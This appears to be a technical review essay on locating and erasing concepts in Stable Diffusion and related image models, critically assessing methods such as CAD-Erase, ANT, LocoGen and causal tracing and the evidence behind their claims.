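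Art styles were harder to separate. Nguyen and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare images from before and after the edit. Erasing Picasso changed images in his style by 0.258 and images in four other artists' styles by 0.127. The erased style changed about twice as much as the others for most artists, and nearly four times as much for Andy Warhol.

### Do the scores predict what removal does?

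Nguyen and colleagues tested the approximation by zeroing a small random set of weights in v1.4, measuring the change in *J* and comparing it with the sum of the scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and found a good correlation. This supports the scores for typical weights, which are not the ones CAD-Erase zeros.

The approximation is weakest for the top-scoring set. A Taylor expansion is reliable for small changes in *J*, but the algorithm selects the weights that should change *J* most. Selection also favours overestimates. A weight such as *c* in the example enters the top set because its score is too high, whereas in a random set such overestimates are rare and partly cancel against underestimates. *J* is a squared distance and cannot fall below zero, so the prediction must be wrong if the top set's scores add up to more than *J*. The published test compares predicted and actual change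 only for random sets, though the same comparison would be easy to run for the top set.

Shah and colleagues give another reason for caution. They compared their regression with other methods, including the weight-times-gradient score, and the regression beat them all for every model and every share of components. In the ResNet-50 comparison above, the best of the other methods, which zeroed components one at a time, scored 0.34. The components were whole filters and rows, and zeroing one of those is a much bigger change than zeroing a single weight. CAD may therefore be more accurate for single weights, but the regression's results are not evidence of CAD's accuracy.

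The erasure results do not depend on the scores having the right size, because a ranking can be useful even if it exaggerates every effect at the top. Zeroing the top-ranked weights did remove the objects. The tables compare CAD with other erasers, but none includes a control in which the same number of weights per row is zeroed at random. The effect on the other nine classes partly substitutes for that control. If zeroing any 0.1% of the weights could erase an object, those classes should have collapsed along with the target, and they did not.

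### Are other concepts unaffected?

Half of Nguyen and colleagues' localisation hypothesis is wrong as stated, because other concepts are affected. Accuracy on the other classes fell in all ten experiments, by 7 points on average. The drop was largest for "garbage truck" and smallest for "golf ball", at 3 points. When the researchers varied the share of zeroed weights, most of the damage to other classes came after the target had almost disappeared, so zeroing fewer weights might have done less harm.

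The way CAD ranks weights probably contributes to the damage. It looks only at the score for the target, so a weight that every object needs can rank as high as one that only springers need. Shah and colleagues handle this differently when they edit classifiers. They compute contributions for a set *T* of target examples and a set *R* of reference examples, and rank each component *i* by a t-statistic:

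$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of the component's contribution over a set. A component that matters equally for everything gets a τ near zero, and so does one whose contribution varies wildly from picture to picture. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they zeroed eight of its 22,720 filters. Accuracy on fences fell from 66% to 20%, and overall accuracy held. The forgetting is less complete than CAD's, and the model is a classifier, but a similar contrast would cost CAD little, since it scores a concept in about a minute.

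The other half of the hypothesis, that the model stops generating the concept, holds for ordinary prompts but less well under white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the edited model's own weights to search for a prompt that brings the concept back. The two attacks in the paper recovered nudity in 69% and 68% of attempts, and churches in 40% and 48%. Nguyen and colleagues count these results in favour of localisation because most of the competing erasure methods were easier to attack. That comparison shows that CAD-Erase is fairly robust for its time, but not that the zeroed weights held all of the concept, since a model that had lost everything it needed to draw a church should not produce one for any prompt.

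### Weights with negative scores

Some weights have negative scores, so zeroing them should strengthen the concept. Nguyen and colleagues consider this their main discovery, because earlier localisation work had looked only for parts of the network that support a concept. To test it, they chose five classes that v1.4 did not always generate recognisably and zeroed the weights with the most negative scores.

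| Class | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 27.6 |
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 98.2 |
| Church | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 94.6 |
| Tench | 80.4 | 93.4 |

Accuracy on the other classes fell by at most 4 points. Zeroing 0.1% of the weights for "naked" raised the I2P count from 798 to 991. These effects are large for a method that only removes weights, and they show that an attacker could use attribution to bring out content as well as suppress it.

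Whether the deleted weights had been suppressing the concept is less clear, because CAD finds them with a different *J*. For amplification, Nguyen and colleagues use the negative of the ordinary training loss on five real photographs of the class. The "negative" weights are therefore those whose removal should help the model predict the noise in those photographs, not the lowest-ranked weights on the list whose top CAD-Erase removes. Deleting them resembles a crude step of fine-tuning on the photographs, and fine-tuning could improve the model's images of cassette players even if no weight had been suppressing them.

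The test is also biased towards a positive result. The researchers picked photographs that ResNet50 already classified correctly, then used it to judge the generated images. An edit would therefore score well if it pushed the model towards images that ResNet50 classifies easily. A second classifier, or a run with photographs of another class, would help to separate the explanations.

If negative weights work against a concept, enlarging them should suppress it. The appendix tests this. Doubling them reduced average accuracy on the target classes from 78% to 3.5% and left 70.6% on the others, almost the same result as zeroing the positive weights. Multiplying by 3 brought the other classes down to 35.8%. Multiplying by 1.5 changed nothing, although a linear model predicts half as much change in *J* at 1.5 as at 2. Classifier accuracy can jump while *J* moves smoothly, so this doesn't refute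 the model, but it shows how little the scores alone reveal about the final image.

### Beyond Stable Diffusion v1.4

CAD has mixed success on later models. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, average accuracy on the erased object fell from 81.0% to 6.0%, although accuracy on churches was still 38%. The other classes lost only about 2 points on average. This 2-point average uses recomputed values because two baseline figures in the paper's table disagree with its own single-class results. Negative weights transferred less well. Zeroing them raised "parachute" from 63.2% to 96.4%, but "cassette player" rose only from 15.6% to 18.6% and the I2P count only from 761 to 786.

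Erasing nudity was less complete on every later model:

| Model | I2P count before | I2P count after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 798 | 43 | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 761 | 277 | 64% |
| SDXL | 748 | 95 | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 514 | 157 | 69% |

For the last two models, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed no more than 0.03% of the weights, a smaller share than on v1.4, so the rows aren't directly comparable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, the edit also lowered the CLIP score from 32.08 to 30.63, compared with a drop of 0.02 on v1.4.

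Yamamoto and colleagues provide the control that CAD lacks, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but for activations rather than weights. They first trained a language model to answer questions about the final image using activations from partway through generation. Then they generated pairs of images from prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door, and scored 1,375 components (mostly attention heads and feed-forward blocks) by how far each moves the language model's answer from one value to the other. They used integrated gradients, with 32 points between the two inputs, because they give more stable scores than the plain first-order estimate.

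To test the top-scoring set, Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the outputs of its components during one generation with those from the other. Swapping avoids the problem Shah and colleagues raise about zeroing, because the later layers receive values the model actually produces. A swap counted as a success if a separate model classified the image as having taken on the other value. Swapping four components succeeded in 56% of cases, against 7.5% for four random components. Swapping 32 succeeded in 86%, against 12.5% for 32 random ones. When Yamamoto and colleagues kept the procedure but took the answers from a model applied to a half-finished image, the success rates fell to 33% with four components and 60% with 32, so the choice of measure matters as much in their method as in CAD. No human checked the separate model's classifications.

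Their scores have the same problem with specificity. Feed-forward blocks near the start of the network, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute and at every step examined. Although a high score was good evidence that a component mattered, it did little to show that the component was specific to one attribute.

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports much cleaner separation in visual autoregressive models, which build an image from coarse to fine without diffusion. Its units are combinations of layer, scale and position. Intervening on the top 5% of units removed a concept while preserving the background, but intervening on the bottom-ranked or randomly chosen units did not achieve this. The selections for two different concepts shared less than 5% of their combined units, which is close to the roughly 2.6% that two random selections of the same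 size would share.

Even an accurate list of scores does not show how the parts work together. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) make this point about CAD and other methods in *DifFRACT*, and instead trace connections in the transformer model FLUX.1. They replace feed-forward blocks with wider networks in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time, and hold the attention pattern fixed for a given prompt. The resulting computation is linear, so the contributions of earlier features and of the recorded replacement errors add up exactly, apart from a constant, without a Taylor approximation. Each graph of these connections explains only one feature at one denoising step, and takes up to 1,000 backward passes, about 40 minutes on a high-end processor. They tested the graphs by changing features during generation and having annotators label the images without knowing which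 ones had been altered. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected an object's habitual colour more often than changing the target feature alone.

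## Does combining maps over prompts and seeds make them more reliable?

A gradient map depends on the prompt and random noise used to compute it. Suppose a developer computes a nudity map from the prompt "a nude woman on a beach" and one random seed. The condition direction δ(c) then covers the beach as well as the nudity, and the seed determines whether the figure appears in close-up or far away. The map will include some weights because of the beach and others because this particular noise pushed their gradients over the threshold.

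Seeds also matter after a model has been edited to erase a concept. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looked safe in a first test may bring the concept back with another ordinary seed, without any attack. The paper plots how strongly a model expresses a concept for different starting noise, and finds that standard unlearning lowers the main peak but leaves other regions where the concept is still strong. These results concern edited models rather than gradient maps, but they suggest that results from one seed don't reliably predict results from others.

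A natural remedy is prompt and seed augmentation, which means computing the map for many prompts and seeds and combining the results. Li and colleagues built it into ANT, the erasure method in *Set You Straight* (ACM Multimedia 2025).

### Keeping only the weights that every map marks

In ANT, a language model first writes many prompts that place the concept in different settings, and the program pairs each prompt with random seeds. For pair *k*, with prompt c_k and seed s_k, it computes the gradient of ANT's loss at the original weights θ_o and applies a threshold γ, as SalUn does for its single map:

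$$m_k = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_o;\, c_k, s_k)\right| \ge \gamma\right)$$

The program then multiplies the K maps together, entry by entry:

$$M = m_1 \odot m_2 \odot \dots \odot m_K$$

Every entry is 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only where all K maps have a 1. Training may change only those weights. This is equivalent to comparing each weight's smallest absolute gradient over all the pairs with γ.

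The intersection should remove the influence of the setting. A weight that matters for sand has a large gradient for the beach prompt but probably not for a prompt set in a studio, and the intersection keeps only weights with large gradients for every prompt. But the prompts share a human figure as well as nudity, and all of them are English sentences that the model must turn into a picture. The intersection can't separate the weights for nudity from the weights for these other shared elements.

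### The loss behind the maps

ANT's loss builds on the experiment in which Li and colleagues reversed the sign of δ(c) partway through generation. For early denoising steps, the loss keeps the guidance towards the prompt, so that the model still forms a natural layout. For later steps it trains the model to move away from what the prompt describes. If δ_o(c) is the original model's condition direction and t′ the step at which the sign changes, the erasing term has the form

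$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \le t'}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \left(\epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\delta_o(c)\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The target in the inner brackets is the original prediction for a blank prompt, shifted away from the concept by η times the condition direction. Other loss terms keep the model's predictions for a blank prompt, called unconditional predictions, close to the original ones.

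The program computes the maps at the original weights, before training has changed anything. At that point each unconditional term is the square of a difference between two identical predictions. The difference is zero, so the gradient is zero as well. These terms restrain the later training, but they have no effect on which weights the maps mark. In the erasing term, the difference at the original weights is

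$$\epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\,\delta_o(c) = (1+\eta)\,\delta_o(c)$$

For a single weight θ_i, the gradient of the erasing term is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{erase}}}{\partial \theta_i} = 2(1+\eta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\partial \theta_i} \cdot \delta_o(c)\right]$$

The dot product is large when a small change in the weight shifts the prediction for the prompt along the condition direction. The objective in Nguyen and colleagues' CAD is the squared length of δ(c) with the unconditional prediction held constant, and its gradient is the expression above without the factor 1 + η. The two methods therefore start from the same gradient, apart from this factor, but average it over different noisy latents and ranges of steps. Unlike CAD, ANT doesn't multiply the gradient by the weight's value, so its maps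 show which weights would be effective to train, not which ones would matter most if removed.

A map computed from SalUn's training loss can miss a weight that serves only the target concept. ANT's loss avoids this problem because it depends on δ(c), and it would do so even with a single map.

The settings also matter because, in this formula, doubling 1 + η doubles the erasing term's gradients, which has the same effect on a map as halving γ. Li and colleagues don't report η, γ, or the number of prompts and seeds they used, so readers can't tell from the paper how large a gradient must be for a weight to count as salient.

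### Results for nudity

Li and colleagues compared three versions of ANT on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the I2P count. They counted 743 exposed body parts for the original model, while Nguyen and colleagues counted 798 for the same model, so each result is best compared with the baseline from its own paper.

| Weights that ANT may train | I2P count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 743 | – |
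| The whole U-Net | 295 | 60% |
| Weights marked in one map | 323 | 57% |
| Weights marked in every map | 23 | 97% |

One map was no better than no map, while the intersection removed nearly everything. In the paper's main comparison with other erasers, SalUn scored 51, so ANT did better, but by far less than the gap between 323 and 23 suggests.

SalUn's result complicates the argument for combining maps, because SalUn uses a single map. But its nudity map averages gradients over 800 images generated from one prompt with many seeds, so it already has some of the benefit of augmentation. SalUn and ANT also train on different losses. ANT's 323 therefore reflects one map combined with ANT's loss and settings, and a single map can evidently do much better.

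It is also odd that the smallest mask, the intersected one, erased the most, since every change it allows was also available when the whole U-Net could change. The gain must therefore come from how training proceeded. Training the whole network may have lowered the loss on the training prompts through changes that didn't carry over to the I2P prompts, and the smaller mask may have prevented this. The learning rate and number of training steps may also have suited the smaller mask better. Fan and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they tested SalUn on a small CIFAR-10 model, where a mask of 10% of the weights was too small to erase airplanes.

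The comparison of the three versions includes no FID or CLIP score, and a low I2P count alone can mislead, because NudeNet also finds no exposed body parts in a ruined image. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports an extreme case in which SAeUron, another eraser, suppressed all six test concepts in 100% of the images, but its average CLIP score on everyday prompts fell to 14.07 from the original model's 25.75. Nothing suggests that ANT's images were that bad, but without quality scores for all three versions, we can't tell how much image quality, if any, was lost when the count dropped from 323 to 23.

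The intersected mask also contains different weights from the single map, and fewer of them. Comparing it with a random mask of the same size, or with the same number of top-ranked weights from one map, would show whether the choice of weights or their number mattered. Li and colleagues did not test a random mask.

### Why a stable count proves little

Li and colleagues also tracked how many weights remained as they added maps. For each of four concepts, the number fell at first and then levelled off at about 100 maps. This does not necessarily mean that the procedure has found the concept's true weights, or that further maps would remove no more.

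The count of shared weights would eventually have levelled off even if the maps had nothing to do with the concept, because adding a map to an intersection can remove weights but not restore them, and the count cannot go below zero.

Even when the curve is flat, the next map may not mark every surviving weight. If a weight has probability *p* of appearing in any one map and the maps are independent, it survives 100 of them with probability p¹⁰⁰. This is 0.37 for *p* = 0.99 and 0.00003 for *p* = 0.9, so the procedure will discard most of the weights that appear in 99 maps out of 100, and will almost certainly discard a weight that has a large gradient for only nine prompts out of ten.

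A made-up case shows how deceptive the curve can be. Suppose the probabilities *p* of the U-Net's 860 million weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that there is no separate group of concept weights. The expected share of weights that survive *n* maps is then

$$\int_0^1 p^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

One map would mark 430 million weights. About 78 million would appear in all of 10 maps, 8.5 million in all of 100, and 4.3 million in all of 200. On a graph that starts at 430 million, the count would look stable between 100 and 200 maps, even though it would fall by half. The list of weights would still be unstable, because a second, independent set of 100 maps would mark only half of the weights found in all of the first 100.

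Comparing two such lists, made from separate sets of prompts and seeds, would test reliability more directly than checking whether one curve flattens. Plotting the count on a logarithmic scale would also help, because a lasting core would appear as a level line and the invented case as a steady decline.

The independence assumption holds only approximately. If the program uses one prompt with ten seeds, a weight that plays no part in that prompt will probably be missing from all ten maps, so they provide less new information than maps from ten different prompts would. Prompts from the same language model may also resemble one another. Both effects let more weights survive than p¹⁰⁰ implies.

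The surviving weights could still contain real information, but judging this requires knowing γ. If each map marked a random half of the U-Net, on average less than one weight would survive 30 maps, so millions surviving 100 maps would show that the maps overlap far more than expected by chance. If each map marked a random 95%, about 5 million weights would survive 100 maps by chance.

### Stable weights need not be specific

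Maps may also agree more than chance predicts because some weights have large gradients for any prompt, for instance those in a layer through which every prompt affects the picture. These weights would appear in all 100 nudity maps, but also in 100 maps for churches. Habbati and colleagues found heavy overlap between the maps of different classes in image classifiers, and in Yamamoto and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the first feed-forward blocks scored highly for every attribute. Intersecting maps from more nudity prompts can't remove such weights, and may even make the problem worse by discarding specialised weights that matter for only some nudity prompts.

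Finding these weights requires prompts without the concept. Methods that use sparse autoencoders already include such prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SharedSAE* (2026) compares prompts that contain the concept with matched prompts that differ only in lacking it, and scores each feature by the difference in its share of the total activation. It excludes features that were active in more than 90% of cases over 3,000 held-out prompts, then chooses the ten highest-scoring features that remain. A feature that common would be especially likely to survive ANT's selection. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) likewise scores features in four cross-attention blocks by how differently they activate on relevant and irrelevant data.

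Matched prompts also solve the problem of the human figure, because the score for "person" cancels out if a nude portrait and a clothed portrait differ only in the clothing. It doesn't cancel out in a comparison with an empty prompt, which is what *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses. Its method, CeFlune, summarises how strongly each whole linear module (a weight matrix with its bias) responds at every denoising step. It averages these responses over several random seeds, once with the concept's prompt and once with an empty one, and selects the modules whose two average curves are not significantly correlated.

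Averaging over seeds makes the curves less noisy, but the test may still select modules that respond to any text, whether it mentions nudity or a church. It can also miss relevant modules, because correlation depends on the shape of the two curves, not their height. If the prompt doubles a module's response at every step, the curves remain perfectly correlated and the module looks inactive. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, CeFlune erased six concepts in 96.8% of images on average, compared with 86.7% for SalUn, though its CLIP score was lower (24.57 against 25.50). However, CeFlune trains with its own loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of modules.

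The same kind of contrast is possible for weights. Selective synaptic dampening, an unlearning method by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important for the data to be forgotten, compared with their importance for the training data as a whole. Shah and colleagues' t-statistic for classifiers uses the same idea. RAZOR, which CeFlune's paper describes briefly, ranks modules of the text encoder by their gradients on both forget and retain concepts.

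For ANT, a simple version would be to compute a second intersection from prompts about clothed people and leave out of the edit any weights that appear in both. This would require twice as many maps but no new theory. It might also exclude too many weights, because a model may well use the same ones for the skin of a bare arm in a clothed portrait and for a nude. The edit might fail without those weights, so a developer would have to decide how much damage to images of bare arms is acceptable.

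### Averaging and voting

Intersection is an unusually strict way to combine maps. Li and colleagues cite SmoothGrad, a 2017 method by Smilkov and colleagues for cleaning up pixel saliency maps. It adds random noise to a picture many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. The equivalent for weights is to average the gradients and then apply the threshold once. A third option is voting, which selects a weight if enough of the maps mark it.

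The three rules can disagree completely. In the invented example below, the threshold γ is 0.3, and five prompt-seed pairs give these gradients for four weights:

| Weight | Gradients for the five pairs | In the intersection? | Average at least 0.3? | Marked by a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *b* | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *c* | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
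| *d* | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | No | Yes | No |

The intersection drops weight *b*, which has the largest effect overall, because of one weak result. It keeps weight *c* because each map discards the sign before applying the threshold, even though different prompts push the weight in opposite directions and training on all of them would leave it mostly unchanged. Averaging keeps *b* and drops *c*, but it also admits *d*, which matters for one pair out of five and may have more to do with that pair's background than with the concept.

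Averaging has a further advantage when noise is the main problem. Averaging 100 independent gradients reduces the random part to a tenth of its size in a single gradient, and with more pairs the average for each weight converges to a fixed value. With an intersection, by contrast, if the noise follows a normal distribution, a weight has an even chance of surviving 100 maps only if its true gradient exceeds γ by about two and a half standard deviations. The required margin keeps growing as the program adds maps, so the selected set depends on how many maps the program combines.

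A single map tends to pick up weights whose gradients merely fluctuate a lot. The intersection's strictness is useful for removing most of them, but averaging over a large enough sample also removes them and keeps weights such as *b*.

Voting is less sensitive than intersection to a single bad map. Some prompt-seed pairs will fail to produce the concept. Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced a recognisable cassette player in only 7.2% of Nguyen and colleagues' test images. A map from a failed picture may lack the weights that matter for cassette players, and under intersection one such map is enough to exclude them. If a weight only has to appear in 90 of 100 maps, it is kept even when ten maps miss it. This threshold is still strict, since a weight with *p* = 0.9 has a 58% chance of being selected and one with *p* = 0.8 has a chance below 1%.

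A lower quota may also suit concepts that take several forms. CAD's nudity edit nearly eliminated exposed female breasts but did little about male genitalia, which suggests that v1.4 may rely on partly different weights for the two. If half the prompts describe men and half describe women, a weight that matters only for men appears in at most half of the maps, so the intersection excludes it. The remaining mask can still be enough for an edit, as ANT's count of 23 suggests, because training can use the shared weights to divert every form of the prompt. But it would be an incomplete list of the weights v1.4 uses to draw nudity.

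Denoising steps need different treatment from seeds. A weight that matters under one seed and not another may be in the map by chance, but a weight that affects only the layout can be expected to matter early in denoising and not later. Requiring a large gradient at every step would exclude such a weight. ANT's maps are also unlikely to find it, because ANT's erasing term covers only the later steps. *SharedSAE* averages its scores over selected steps, and CeFlune keeps the whole sequence of responses. SDErasure selects the steps that are most critical for the concept, and *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) groups it with ANT as a method that treats denoising steps differently. For maps, a reasonable compromise would be to average or vote across seeds within each stage of denoising, and then keep a weight if it qualifies in any stage.

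### Do varied prompts help?

Research outside the work on maps also supports varying the prompts. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a keyword is only a "narrow point estimate" of a visual concept. People can ask for Barack Obama by name or as the first Black president of the United States, and a method that trains only on the name may miss the description. A keyword can also cover too much. The concepts "man" and "woman" both include faces and bodies, so erasing one can damage the other.

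Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, changes the training prompts and computes no saliency map. A language model adds everyday contexts to the keyword, so that "a photo of Henry Cavill" becomes "a photo of Henry Cavill waving". The replacement prompt receives the same context, so training does not push the model to erase the waving. The researchers generate several images from each candidate prompt with different seeds and keep only the prompts that reliably produce the concept. This check could also help ANT, because one image that fails to show the concept can remove relevant weights from an intersection of maps.

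They added the method to five existing erasers on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including the newer AP, AGE and ACE. The original model's I2P count was again 743.

| Eraser | I2P count with keyword | I2P count with varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 253 | 196 |
| ESD | 377 | 212 |
| AP | 355 | 172 |
| AGE | 300 | 244 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 |

Four of the five erasers improved, and ESD, AP and AGE also had better FID and CLIP scores than before. ACE, which already left very little nudity, got slightly worse, and its FID rose from 14.63 to 16.02. UCE improved, but its CLIP score fell from 31.27 to 29.30. Because UCE edits the cross-attention matrices directly, the researchers don't use whole new prompts for it. They leave the prompt's template words unchanged and mix a small amount of other embeddings, such as those of "an actor", into the words that name the concept. The method therefore helps several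 erasers, but less consistently than the paper's summary claims.

The tests on celebrities give more evidence about specificity. Pham and colleagues erased ten people at once and had a vision-language model rate how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones, with the ratings converted to percentages. Varied prompts made the ESD and AP edits stronger and more selective. ESD's score for the erased celebrities fell from 11.8 to 5.5, and its score for fifteen others rose from 31.7 to 46.2. AP's score for the others rose from 15.0 to 51.2. With UCE, however, the score for the others fell from 31.4 to 24.4.

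When Pham and colleagues erased Henry Cavill with ESD, moderately detailed prompts gave the best balance, and very detailed ones weakened the erasure. In the most detailed prompts, he jogs over a bridge at dawn next to another man, and they think the scenery and the second person mask the signal for his face. The same should happen in a gradient map, where δ(c) reflects the whole prompt. If the bridge takes up most of the picture, weights for the face may fall below the threshold, and intersecting the maps would then remove them permanently.

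The number of prompts mattered less, and with simple contexts, results stayed stable between 5 and 50. Training and map-making are different tasks, so this doesn't show that 50 maps would be enough. But it suggests that a few well-chosen, verified prompts may work better than a long list, particularly when any one prompt can exclude a weight.

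## Is a concept held in a few weights or spread through the network?

Saliency maps and attribution scores rank individual weights, while an older line of work treats each layer as a unit. In the best-known result from that work, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) concluded that knowledge of objects and styles is spread across many parts of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion v1.4. This seems to contradict the finding that zeroing 0.1% of the same model's weights removes the English springer. Nguyen and colleagues proposed their localisation hypothesis partly in reply to the 2023 paper.

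### Restoring one layer at a time

The 2023 study used causal tracing, a method from research on language models. It involves generating an image three times from the same prompt, such as "A photo of a dog in a forest". The first run is normal and records every layer's activations. The second adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of "dog", and the model draws a forest without a dog. The third keeps the noise but replaces one layer's activations, at every denoising step, with those from the first run. If the dog comes back, the layer counts as causal.

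To do this at scale, Basu and colleagues measured how well each image matches the original caption *c*:

$$\text{effect of layer } i = \left|\,\text{CLIP}(x_i^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|$$

The corrupted image is the same whichever layer the program restores, so the researchers compared layers by the restored image's score alone. To set a cut-off, they had people judge restored images for ten prompts per attribute, kept the layers that passed on all ten, and used the lowest average score among those layers. The full test covered 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. The researchers left out viewpoint and number because v1.4 often got these wrong even without interference.

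Many of the U-Net's 70 layers were causal, with more of them in the second half, where the network works back up to full resolution. The layers that mattered differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back an artist's style but not an object, a colour or an action. Restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net brought back only actions, and restoring an early residual block brought back objects. Basu and colleagues therefore described the U-Net's knowledge as distributed, in contrast to language models, where earlier work had traced facts to a few neighbouring layers in the middle of the network.

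The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a layer can restore the dog by passing on a half-finished picture, whatever its own weights do. By the later denoising steps of the normal run, the latent and the activations the program copies already contain a recognisable dog. A further test in the same paper fits this reading. The researchers replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and a single residual block still brought the object back. They concluded that active causal layers can bypass the text entirely. But if later layers can finish the dog without usable text, the copied activations must already have contained most of it.

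Each causal layer can restore the concept by itself, but it doesn't follow that an editor would have to change all of them, although the group argued this in a later paper. The copied activations come from a run in which every earlier layer worked normally. After an edit to the weights, the model has no such run to copy from, and damage in one place can affect everything computed after it.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder. Of its 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the image, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This held for all four attributes, and sample images from Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger encoder with 46 layers, showed the same pattern. The layer's position may be part of the reason, since every later layer builds on its output, but it can't be the whole reason, because restoring the next layer did not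 work.

Editing that one layer removed Van Gogh's style from ordinary prompts, but the prompt "Starry Night painting", which doesn't name the artist, still produced it. Similarly, after an edit that mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared when the prompt described the scenery of Paris. The U-Net could evidently still draw both, so the text encoder layer seems to hold the model's interpretation of a name, while the information the U-Net needs to draw the style or object is stored elsewhere.

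### Withholding the word from a few layers

Causal tracing did not transfer well to newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that only about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal in SDXL, and that none had a strong effect in DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder. Neither model had a single causal layer in its text encoder. The researchers suggest that such a layer appears only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder alone. One possible reason for SDXL's result is that it has two text encoders, so if noise corrupts the word in both, repairing one layer in one of them leaves the other's output corrupted.

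Their replacement, LocoGen, works the other way round. All the cross-attention layers normally receive the same encoded prompt. LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers a different one. Most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a painting". If the style disappears, those two layers controlled it. For a window of *m* neighbouring layers starting at layer *j*, the program generates an image x_i for each of *N* test prompts T_i and looks for the window that hurts the match most:

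$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIP}\left(x_i^{(j,m)},\, T_i\right)$$

The researchers start with small windows and increase the size, *m*, until the score passes a threshold. For "facts", such as who appears when the prompt asks for the President of the United States, they instead look for the window that best matches the substitute prompt.

| Model | Window size | Style | Objects | Facts |
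|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2 | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 |
| OpenJourney | 2 | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 2 or 3 | from layer 8 | from layer 8 | from layer 7 |
| SDXL | 3 to 5 | from layer 45 | from layer 15 | from layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 3 | varies by prompt | varies by prompt | varies by prompt |

The ranges reflect discrepancies between the paper's text and its appendix. The layer numbers are also ambiguous because the appendix counts key and value matrices separately. These numbers are best used to compare attributes within one model.

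Version 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers and SDXL has 70, so the windows are small in both. OpenJourney shares v1.5's architecture but was trained further on images from Midjourney, and its concepts are in the same locations. The researchers infer that location depends more on architecture than on training data. The evidence doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning starts from a model whose concepts already have locations. Training the same architecture twice from scratch would be a better test. In DeepFloyd, the location varied by prompt. Van Gogh's style responded to a change starting at layer 12 and Monet's to one starting at layer 16, while "The British Monarch" responded from layer 6 and "The President of the United States" from layer 12.

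LocoGen and causal tracing disagree about the U-Net because they test different things. Causal tracing has every layer but one work from a corrupted word, and tests whether that one layer is enough to restore the concept. LocoGen keeps the right word at nearly every layer and tests whether the image still shows the concept when a few layers don't receive it. A style might easily need the artist's name at two particular layers and still be recoverable from the activations of twenty others.

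The search also favours placing a concept in a few adjacent layers. LocoGen tests only neighbouring layers, which for pairs in v1.5 means 15 of the 120 possible combinations. If a style depended on one early and one late layer, the search would return a wide window or nothing. Because it tests only cross-attention, it finds where the U-Net receives the word, which may not be where it generates brushstrokes or fur.

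To check the located layers, five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the substitution and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper's headline figure, 92.58%, is the share of ratings above 1, so it counts even a slight change as a success. The ratings vary a good deal.

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more (%) | Rated 3 or more (%) | Rated 4 or more (%) | Rated 5 (%) |
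|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100.0 | 95.8 | 86.7 | 59.2 |
| Objects | 92.2 | 81.1 | 62.2 | 39.4 |
| Style | 90.3 | 63.6 | 37.5 | 13.9 |

For style, raters saw a complete change in about one case in seven. The chosen layers clearly have a strong influence, but part of an artist's style often remains when those layers aren't given the artist's name. The raters saw no pairs made by altering other layers, so the evidence that the chosen layers matter more than others comes from CLIP scores and sample images.

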